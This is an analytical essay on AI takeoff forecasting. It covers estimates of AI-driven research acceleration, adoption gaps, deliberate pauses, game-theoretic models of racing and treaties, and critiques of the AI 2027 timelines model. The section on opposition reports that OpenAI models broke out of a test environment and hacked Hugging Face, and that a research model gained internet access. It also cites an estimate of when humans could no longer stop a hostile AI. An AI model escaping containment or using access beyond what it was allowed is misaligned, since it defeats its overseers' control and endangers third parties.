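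If σ is very low, compute and labour each limit the other, and the scarcer one matters most. Companies have been adding chips much faster than people, so labour should by now be the scarcer input, and adding a lot of it would help a lot. This doesn't settle the value of σ, but it makes it harder to argue that compute is the only input that matters.

### Cotra's calculation

In November 2026, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from that figure to the labour uplift (how many times faster researchers work with AI's help) that could explain it. She had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

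Cotra splits the growth of effective compute into a software part and a hardware part. She assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so faster software improvement supplied the whole gain. If software used to provide half of all progress, it must now be improving three times as fast. If it used to provide two-thirds, it must be improving two and a half times as fast. Her range is about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and that it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

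Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, and that experiment compute has not sped up either. Under these assumptions, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. If labour's weight is a third instead of a half, it takes 8 to 27 times the labour. With σ at 0.5 instead of 1, software progress could never triple, however much labour Anthropic had.

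Cotra's last step allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce grows only at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift reaches about 10 after several months, though she says "substantially more or less is plausible".

In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues used for the software loop, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. Suppose software starts improving twice as fast, which at first takes 4 times the labour. After six months it is half a year ahead of schedule, each further gain takes 1.7 times as much research as it would have on the old schedule, and keeping up that pace takes 12 times the labour. After a year it takes 36 times. So Cotra's figure of 10 depends on how long AI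 has been driving the acceleration, and METR's evidence on that is mostly redacted.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This is different from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Other estimates suggest that a somewhat smaller increase in labour would be enough. In April 2026, before METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold labour uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Cotra's first two steps, run forwards from the same uplift, give 1.5 to 1.7 times, so the two largely agree on this part. METR (2026), in a July note on Anthropic's researchers, guessed that an uplift of around 3.5 times would double overall research and development.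 Neither estimate includes the last step of Cotra's calculation, which accounts for much of the remaining difference.

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic staff report for themselves. I wouldn't put much weight on this match.

According to Infobae, the staff figures came from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Code volume is also a poor measure of the gain, because METR notes that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. AI may also speed people up more than 20 times on minor code they would not otherwise have written, which is worth only 5% to 20% as much as their normal code. At 10%, a twentyfold gain in speed is a twofold gain in value. METR (2026) therefore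 asked technical workers about speed and value separately in its May survey.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiment compute, because a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He uses Greenblatt's version of the equation, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress takes a 3.5-fold increase in labour if compute stays fixed, but only a twofold increase if compute also doubles. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He infers from Anthropic's incentives that it gave its researchers more compute, which outsiders cannot check. If he is right, the labour uplift is well below 10, and further acceleration depends more on the supply of chips.

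Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, according to which extra labour should have made little difference without extra compute. That inference is weaker if experiment compute also rose. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. He adds that some algorithms may only work at larger training scales, so software progress could slow if training runs stopped growing. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck, in experiment compute or elsewhere, in the next 12 months. But in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR also says that it is not confident and that its understanding changed several times during the assessment.

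The range for a fully automated laboratory is even wider. Forethought estimates that AI able to automate AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If software provides half of all progress and hardware keeps improving at the same rate, overall progress would be 1.5 to 16.5 times as fast, with a median of 4.5.

### From ability to use

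AI developers can learn some of what they need to know only outside the laboratory. Newman gives the example of Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, which goes back 20 years. When Waymo rented a parking lot next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night, which its developers had evidently not foreseen. If other abilities also depend on feedback from real use, slow adoption will slow research as well as its effects.

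Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defines the diffusion gap as the time from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. This includes releasing the AI, getting past regulation and adapting it to particular uses. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under 3 years and a 50% chance that it is under 10. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, so he halves that figure.

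The case for a long gap is strongest where the obstacle doesn't depend on the AI's ability. For example, a law that requires a human signature applies however capable the system is. Regulation accounts for almost all of the probability Alexander gives to gaps of more than ten years. Trust can also be an obstacle. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, written in May 2026 after a new record for autonomous work, argues that such records won't by themselves persuade American companies to hand over control. Physical work adds further delays, because many people usually have to tinker with a new technology before anyone can build the next version.

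The best reply is that AI could do much of the work of adoption. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire IT departments, security experts and software specialists. An AI that can do most knowledge work could fill those roles and train the employees too. Alexander thinks this outweighs the other considerations once AI is superintelligent. He also notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo by only about five years, and that AI can start in jobs that need no approval and build a safety record there.

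This reply works well against shortages of skill but less well against legal requirements or owners who do not want to give up control. A forecaster could reasonably expect a gap of two or three years in an unregulated office job and a much longer one in medicine. The forecaster would then need to decide which jobs make up the first half.

Even where people do use AI, output may rise much less than activity. For example, if AI made writing code three times as fast and changed nothing else, and coding had been a third of the work behind each software release, Amdahl's law implies that releases would rise by only about 29%. Downloads may rise even less, since users need only so much new software.

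Adoption may also be slow today because of what AI companies have chosen to work on. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that companies serious about winning the AI race are trying to automate AI research, and have little reason to automate other jobs except to raise or earn money. Delays in automating other jobs may then only mean that nobody has tried very hard, whereas delays in automating AI research are a sign of real difficulty. If so, other fields could catch up quickly once the companies turned to them. That would shorten the part of the gap caused by unsuitable products, but not the part caused by regulation.

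### How much the estimate changes

Whether a forecast should include adoption depends on which takeoff it describes:

| Span | Includes adoption? | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC to superintelligence (Lifland, December 2025) | No | 60% under 3 years |
| AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% (Davidson, 2023) | No, but assumes changes of up to a year | 50% under 3 years |
| AI for 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields (Alexander) | No | 50% under 4 years |
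| AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does half of them (Alexander) | Yes | 50% under 10 years |
| AI in use for 20% of economic tasks to over 95% (Davidson, 2023) | Yes | About 10 years |

In both Davidson's and Alexander's figures, the forecast time until AI transforms work is less than half as long if it counts only AI's abilities and leaves out adoption. Alexander expects that, in most cases, superhuman AI will arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. Lognormal curves fitted to his figures put the chance of this at roughly 65%, if the time from human-level to superhuman AI is independent of the time human-level AI takes to spread. The two probably aren't independent, because superhuman AI could speed up adoption.

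Leaving out adoption also exaggerates the effect of faster research. Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, about eight years after he wrote. Adding his median diffusion gap of 10 years gives a wait of 18 years before AI does half of those jobs, though adding two medians is only a rough way to combine them. If research went twice as fast, the first eight years would become four, but the whole wait would fall only to 14 years, or by 22%. With a diffusion gap of three years, the same speedup would cut the wait from 11 years to seven, or by 36%.

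Some dangers, however, may not require widespread adoption. Alexander separately estimates the time from AI that can do most knowledge work to the point where humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes under three years and a 50% chance that it takes under ten. These estimates are similar to those for his diffusion gap because he thinks reaching that point probably requires either widespread use or a far more capable AI. But an AI that was extremely good at persuasion might reach it before either, and a forecast that added the full diffusion gap would then predict the danger years too late.

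## Opposition and deliberate slowdowns

Governments, companies and the public may deliberately slow a takeoff, which chip shortages and slow adoption can also hold back. Deliberate slowdowns are harder to model than those other constraints because they depend on decisions that people will make partly in response to the takeoff itself.

Visible danger makes opposition more likely. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Competition limits slowdowns. A forum post, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, describes a hypothetical in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and finds that its evidence of safety has failed. Under the company's policy, it would have to delay development until it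 either showed it had contained the risk or lost its lead, so the delay would last at most about two months.

A faster takeoff would alarm more people but give them less time to act. In the 18-month takeoff that Gan simulates, the second half of the capability gain takes only three months. If legislators became alarmed at the start of those three months and needed a year to pass a law, the takeoff would be over before they finished.

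Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. Lifland and colleagues published their short timelines in November 2026 together with a call for an industry-wide pause, which thezvi quotes. If they persuade companies to pause, their dates will be wrong, even if they would have been right without the pause.

### Putting the missing factor back

The usual solution is a conditional forecast, such as the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a SAR in 2027, which assumes no deliberate slowdown. But the condition is easy to leave out. In a short message quoted by thezvi, Lifland says his median for SAR has moved from about 2030 to 2027, and he doesn't mention slowdowns. A reader who takes this as an unconditional forecast is assigning zero probability to a slowdown, probably without meaning to.

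Restoring the missing factor takes three numbers. Suppose a takeoff has a 70% chance of finishing within 18 months without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each one is:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55

The conditional forecast is 70% and the unconditional one is 55%. The unconditional figure depends on how likely a slowdown is and how severe it would be:

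| Chance of a slowdown | Severe slowdown (20% chance of finishing in time) | Moderate (40%) | Mild (60%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | 67% | 69% |
| 30% | 55% | 61% | 67% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| 70% | 35% | 49% | 63% |

Each extra ten percentage points of probability assigned to a slowdown lowers the final estimate by five points if the slowdown is severe, but by only one if it is mild. Two forecasters who both think a slowdown is 50% likely could therefore end up 20 points apart because one has a treaty in mind and the other a short pause.

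The calculation also assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether the takeoff is fast or slow. If danger provokes opposition, slowdowns will happen mostly in the cases that would otherwise have finished early. Suppose a slowdown happens in 40% of the cases that would have finished within 18 months and in about 7% of the others. Its overall probability is still 30%, but the chance of finishing in time falls from 55% to 50%. (Of the 70 fast cases in every 100, 42 escape a slowdown. Two-sevenths of the other 28 finish in time anyway, the same fraction as in the first calculation.)

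### How much delay the events of 2026 caused

The events of 2026 give some evidence about how severe a slowdown might be:

| Event | What it held up | Documented delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's first pause, announced in August | Some training of models intended for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's second pause, in September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, in September | A public release planned for October | Length unknown |
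| Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November | Pre-training of its next model | At least 6 weeks, planned |
| Anthropic's new waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |
| Four leading labs' support for a slower pace, in September | Nothing directly | None |
| White House accord, in September | Nothing directly | None |

OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Fortune reports that the company's largest planned runs were still on hold when it announced the pause, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI also had to rebuild its security. It wrote in August that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the total delay was probably longer than the pause. The second pause followed an incident in which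 a research model gained internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic's delay is the longest with a stated length. The company moved pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a proactive decision and said no security incident had prompted it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. That could slow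 research even after pre-training starts. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

None of these delays is nearly as severe as the slowdown in the worked example. Suppose that, without a slowdown, takeoff length has a lognormal distribution with a median of 12 months and a 70% chance of being under 18 months. A complete stop of six weeks would lower that chance to 66%, and it would take a stop of nearly a year to lower it to 20%. A forecaster who expects more pauses like those of 2026 should therefore use a probability close to 70% for the slowdown case, which will barely change the overall forecast.

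A six-week pause in research may lengthen the takeoff by less than six weeks. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so research resumes with more chips. The model estimates that a complete six-week halt at the start of an 18-month takeoff adds about two weeks. The same halt starting in month 16 adds about five weeks, because less research remains to benefit from the extra chips.

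### Training, release, construction and rivals

The effect of a slowdown also depends on what it delays. Cancelling a model's release, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, keeps the model from customers and so delays AI's effects on the economy. It delays progress in AI's abilities only if the company also stops using the model for research, or if lost revenue leaves the company with fewer chips.

Opposition to data-centre construction works more slowly, since buildings that are nearly complete will probably still open. But it can affect every company that needs the chips, including those that would never agree to pause. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months. His equations imply that the takeoff would last 18 months at that rate, 22 months if computing power doubled only once a year from the start of the takeoff, and nearly 32 months if it stopped growing altogether. A construction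 pause in a single state would have much less effect, because developers could build elsewhere.

When one company pauses alone, its lead limits how much it can delay the frontier. Suppose a rival is two months behind and moving at the same speed. If the leader stops for six weeks, it is still ahead when it restarts, and the frontier is delayed by six weeks. If it stops for six months, the rival overtakes it, and the frontier is delayed by only two months. The delay could be longer if the rival relies on the leader's discoveries, because the rival would then slow down too.

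Public support for slowing down is weaker evidence than a halted training run. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic from mid-August to late October and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled from a year earlier. That comparison can't show whether anything changed after 12 September, but it doesn't suggest restraint.

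### From pledges to binding rules

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. It is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not address how fast companies develop AI. It might still delay development if an auditor found a serious problem and the company chose to act on it.

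Amodei argued in November that only a law could make every company comply. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes one of his proposals, under which companies would initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Regulators could extend this period considerably. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter, voluntary version of the same rule.

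A rule that makes researchers wait before using a new model delays research by less than the full waiting period, because they can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 15% faster, a 14-day wait loses about two days of progress and a 90-day wait loses 12. If the new model would double the speed of research, the losses are 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI helps researchers modestly, and a larger effect once the feedback loop between AI and research becomes strong. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

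OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as companies demonstrated better safeguards. They did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. UA.News adds that an agreement between competitors to slow down might count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. A government mandate would reduce that legal risk, but it needs political support. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, also disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

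Investors seem to have tolerated a short delay, though a longer pause would test them more. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but a broker also recommended them and the company joined an MSCI index that day.

### Models of racing and restraint

Two papers the economist Li Gan published in November 2026 model why companies and countries race and what might hold them back. Both take their main inputs from the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff from AC to TED-AI with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan says these inputs are illustrative, so the results describe a scenario rather than predict what will happen.

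The first paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all of them. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. Gan sets the strength of the prize incentive so that racing companies use 50% of their computing power for this research, then uses the model to estimate how much a common rule would slow them down.

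The rule that is jointly best for the three companies cuts the research share to 0.06% and stretches the takeoff to 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The rule is this extreme largely because Gan assumes a high chance of catastrophe at full speed. When he lowers that chance to 25%, the best research share rises to 0.72%, which by his formula gives a takeoff of about 48 months.

If only one company adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety gain it would get if all three followed the rule. Moderate cuts also add little time. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 22, because computing power keeps growing and extra research has diminishing returns. Doubling the takeoff to 36 months would require cutting the share to about 3.4%.

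*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines two countries considering a joint pause. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries. Both countries keep adding computing power during a pause, so a secret programme launched later would need less time to catch up, 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

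Inspections have to make such a breakout unattractive. In Gan's example, cooperating is worth 2.5 to each country, getting away with a secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country that expects its rival to catch it with probability p can expect 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) from cheating, which is no better than cooperating once p reaches about 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to catch cheating with that probability, so monitoring has to become more intensive. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 at the start of the pause and by 1.80 after two years. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would accept monitoring after month 18.9, when the reduction reaches 1.5.

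| | 18-month full-speed takeoff | 36-month full-speed takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeoff under a common rule for companies | 69 months | 84 months |
| Chance of catastrophe when companies race | 75% | 75% |
| Under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Last month in which a pause between countries is worth its cost | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| If both countries also do the same safety research | 25.5 | 31.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe when countries race | 80% | 87% |
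| After a joint 36-month pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The length of the takeoff barely changes how long the basic agreement lasts, but halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and did not depend on its discoveries, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the countries could not sustain a pause even at the original monitoring cost. The low chances of catastrophe also depend on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes its takeoff. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is 79% instead of 7%.

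Restraint by one country can backfire in this model. Gan tests a domestic rule like Amodei's waiting period, which makes the leader's companies do their research with an AI model from some months earlier. Without a foreign rival, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But if the follower is racing, the rule raises the global chance from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up.

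Gan notes that there is no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control, and he does not present month 18.9 as the expected lifetime of a treaty. Even in the months when the benefits of cooperation outweigh the drawbacks, racing remains a stable outcome if each country expects the other to race. The model therefore gives no probability that the countries would agree to pause, so a forecaster has to estimate that separately.

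## Design choices and the choice of model

Developers' technical decisions affect which equation describes a takeoff because they change what is being built, whereas a pause changes how fast developers work. A forecaster has to choose an equation before developers have made those decisions, which creates structural uncertainty about which equation is right.

One design choice that affects which model a forecast should use is how developers train the AI. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland recalls that in 2024 Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require planning and noticing mistakes. He thought developers had done little training on such tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. From 2024 companies scaled up reinforcement learning, a related kind of training, and the length of task that AI could complete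 began to double faster. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards thinking this speedup was temporary and would fade once reinforcement learning used most of the available training compute. It could also have been a shift to a new steady pace or the start of a lasting acceleration, and each of the three possibilities needs a different equation.

Developers also decide how much computing power to spend on experiments. The April 2025 timelines model behind *AI 2027* treated labour as the only input to better software. The later addition of experiment compute delayed the project's forecast date for a superhuman coder by about a year. If companies switched to research that needs fewer experiments, that correction would be too large.

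The biggest unknown is whether present methods are enough. In a comment on *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, one AI safety researcher gave a more than 50% chance that superintelligence needs at least one more breakthrough. Suppose, for example, that AI will reach some milestone in three years if present methods are enough, but there is a 60% chance that it first needs a breakthrough. The breakthrough is equally likely to come at any time and takes ten years on average. The median wait for the milestone then rises from three years to about five, but the 90th percentile rises to 21. Kokotajlo answers that AI could speed up research enough to find the missing method soon. If the breakthrough takes two years on average instead of ten, the 90th percentile falls to about six and a half years.

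### One series, two equations

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person about 15 minutes. Suppose the next doubling of this task length takes four and a half months. In an exponential forecast, every later doubling also takes four and a half months, while in a super-exponential forecast, each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before.

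| Task length (2,000 working hours a year) | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 9 months | 9 months |
| 8 hours | 23 months | 18 months |
| 1 working week | 33 months | 24 months |
| 1 working year | 58 months | 34 months |
| 100 working years | 88 months | 39 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The doubling times in the last column form a geometric series. If the first is T and each is 0.9 times the one before, they add up to T/(1 − 0.9), or 10T. With T at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. By then, the exponential forecast has reached 256 hours, or a little over six working weeks.

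The starting length does not appear in that sum. Even if AI could do only 15-millisecond tasks today, the second forecast would reach infinity after 45 months, as long as the next doubling still took four and a half months. It would reach a working year only nine months later than in the table, while the exponential forecast would reach it almost six years later.

The choice of equation also affects how much each input matters. People disagree greatly about the length of task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers. Raising that length from one working year to ten adds 15 months to the exponential forecast but only three to the super-exponential one. The super-exponential forecast is more sensitive to how quickly the doubling time shrinks. It reaches tasks of one working year after 26 months if each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, and after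 44 months if each takes 5% less.

### titotal's criticism of the timelines model

The April 2025 model gave 45% weight to a super-exponential curve of this kind, 45% to an exponential one and 10% to slower growth. It measured progress in something close to effective compute instead of months, and then added AI's help with research, which made the dates earlier still. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model's date for the first superhuman coder. The critique did not cover the separate takeoff forecast.

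titotal first objected that the project had given little reason for the curve. One of its reasons was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make past progress look faster than it was, and the project withdrew the argument. titotal also doubted that task lengths get easier to double as they grow. An amateur can often do a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project takes experience, and AI has fewer examples of such projects to learn from.

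The project's reply gives two better arguments. The first is that METR measures a task by how long it takes a person, so an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which a constant doubling time can never produce. The second is that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which a worker uses repeatedly. An AI that can do a thousand-year task has little left to learn for a two-thousand-year task, whereas going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task may require a lot of new specialised knowledge.

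The first argument depends on how task length is defined. If length meant the number of steps, some tasks might always be too long for any AI. Even with METR's definition, the argument shows only that doubling times must eventually shorten. The project concedes that growth could conceivably stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, although it expects the change to show earlier. Neither argument gives a reason for 10% in particular.

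titotal's most striking objection was that the starting length barely affected the most likely date for a superhuman coder. titotal reported that when a reader reran the simulation with a start of 15 nanoseconds, that date was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because the simulations with exponential growth had much further to go.

The project answers that anyone who lowers the starting length should also lengthen the first doubling. The difficulty of a doubling depends on what AI can already do, so the whole curve should move to the right. In the example above, a 15-millisecond start would then come with a first doubling of about two years, and the curve would reach infinity after 20 years instead of 45 months. This is a good answer to the thought experiment, but the curve still depends on the current doubling time, which the forecasters put anywhere from 2.5 to 9 months. With those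 values, the curve reaches infinity after 25 and 90 months respectively, not counting any help from AI research.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched earlier measurements. The super-exponential version fitted them badly. The model also implied that AI had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been without AI, which made no sense.

Much of this came from a coding error. The model estimated how AI's contribution would grow from a speed multiplier of about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 with a superhuman coder. At the halfway point it used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland meant to take the geometric mean of the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and add 1 back, which gives 1.87. With the error fixed, the super-exponential curve fits the past much better and the exponential one fits the earliest points worse. The project says the good fit was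 partly luck, since nobody had tested it before publication.

Even a good fit to the data would not settle which curve to use. titotal drew another curve with three adjustable numbers that matched METR's data about as well as the super-exponential one. It gave a time horizon of a few months by 2030, while the super-exponential curve gave an infinite one. Six such curves, each with a plausible reason for ignoring some of the data, gave arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. The project liked this part of the critique and agreed that the few, noisy data points are weak evidence for either shape.

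Some inputs had no error bars. The simulation fixed the starting length at 15 minutes and the rate of shortening at 10% in every run, although the rate of shortening has a large effect on the result. A June 2025 update let that rate vary. The project thought uncertainty about the starting length would make little difference. That is true of its curve, but this insensitivity is part of what titotal criticized.

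### What the project changed

Correcting the error in AI's contribution made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Together with the other fixes, including those suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid both critics $500.

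The AI Futures Model of December 2025 moved the date for a superhuman coder again. With median inputs, it puts the date at December 2031, while the old model with super-exponential growth put it at January 2027. The project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller contribution from AI before it can do all coding. The old model had inadvertently assumed that software does not get harder to improve, so if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Slower growth in chips and staff accounts for about another year, experiment compute for a year, and revised inputs for the last.

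At least part of that change came from replacing the equation, though the new model keeps the super-exponential curve that titotal disliked. Lifland told AXRP that he now gives about 90% weight to super-exponential growth, with a wide range for how strong it is. In some cases each doubling needs 99% as much progress in effective compute as the last, which is nearly exponential growth.

The assumed shape of growth still affects the forecast in the new model. With Kokotajlo's inputs, switching to exponential growth moves the date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. If he also uses the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date becomes 2030, so this disputed input has nearly as much effect as the disputed equation.

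### What carries over to takeoff

The most important shared feature is the geometric series, which also describes the feedback loop in a takeoff. There too, a modest error in the ratio between doublings can determine whether a simulation produces an explosion. The project's own central ratio has already crossed the threshold of 1, rising from about 0.7 in April 2025 to 1.2 (for research taste alone) in the newer model.

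Other criticisms matter less for takeoff. The coding error had a large effect because 1.1 is so close to 1, but it has little effect between the takeoff forecast's multipliers of 5 and 25, where the mistaken method gives 11.2 at the halfway point and the intended one gives 10.8. The takeoff forecast already allowed for software getting harder to improve. Time horizons play almost no part once AI has automated coding, so doubts about METR's trend affect the start of the takeoff much more than its length.

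The problem of fitting past data is worse for takeoff models than for timelines models. titotal could run the timelines model backwards because measurements from earlier years existed. Nobody has measurements from the period after full coding automation, so a takeoff model could contain a comparable mistake without giving obviously absurd results for past years.

### Running several models

A forecaster who doubts the equation can run several and give each a weight, keeping some probability for the chance that none is right. Suppose someone considers three accounts of takeoff:

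| Account | Weight | Chance of takeoff in under 1 year | In under 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doublings keep getting shorter | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Doublings stay the same length or get longer | 35% | 10% | 50% |
| Progress has to wait for a new method | 15% | 2% | 10% |
| None of these | 10% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Combined | 100% | 28% to 38% | 55% to 65% |

The first three rows contribute 36, 17.5 and 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under three years, a total of 55. The last row adds between 0 and 10. Leaving it out and rescaling the other weights would give 61%, but this implicitly assumes that the unknown account gives the same chance as the weighted average of the known ones.

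Combining the probabilities is better than averaging the dates. In the earlier example, the two curves reached a working year after 34 and 58 months. The average is 46 months, which matches neither curve. A forecaster who was sure of the inputs and gave the curves weights of 51% and 49% would have a median of 34 months, and swapping those weights would move it to 58. Uncertain inputs make the jump less abrupt, but a median that depends on such a small change in weight is a poor summary. Forecasters should report both dates with their weights.

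Models that share reasoning may not provide independent evidence. The project published two timelines models in April 2025, and with Lifland's inputs they gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028. The second appeared to start from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but its makers had adjusted the RE-Bench forecast by hand. It also used much of the first model's reasoning about time horizons and AI's help with research, so agreement between the two was weak support for either. The project later dropped the RE-Bench part.

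### Where the weights come from

No takeoff has been observed, so nobody can count how often each kind of model has been right. Lifland's original weights were partly a compromise. He told AXRP that super-exponential growth had seemed right to him, but he gave it the same weight as exponential growth because it had little empirical support and other people disagreed. The later move to 90% came mostly from thinking the arguments through and very little from new data.

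Making such a judgement before seeing its result protects against choosing a ratio for the date it produces. Lifland estimated how much harder some increases in task length would be than others before working out what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling of task length needs about 0.93 times as much progress as the last. With 40-hour weeks, that makes the longer step about two-thirds as hard as the shorter one. His comparison of one to four weeks with one to four years implied a ratio of 0.7, which makes the longer step only about a seventh as hard. No single ratio fits both answers, and he settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data poorly. The answers are still one person's intuitions about programming.

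Near-term predictions offer a better test where the models disagree, though the differences are small at first. After one year, the two curves in the example give task lengths of 95 and 115 minutes. After two years they give 10 and 38 hours, but a constant doubling time of 3.3 months would also give 38 hours. Even the starting date can change how a result looks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, managed 26 minutes. Measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, that is a doubling time of seven months, close to the long-run trend. Measured from the model's publication on 1 April, it is a little over five. (The project gives about four, because it counts 3.2 months between dates that are 4.2 months apart.)

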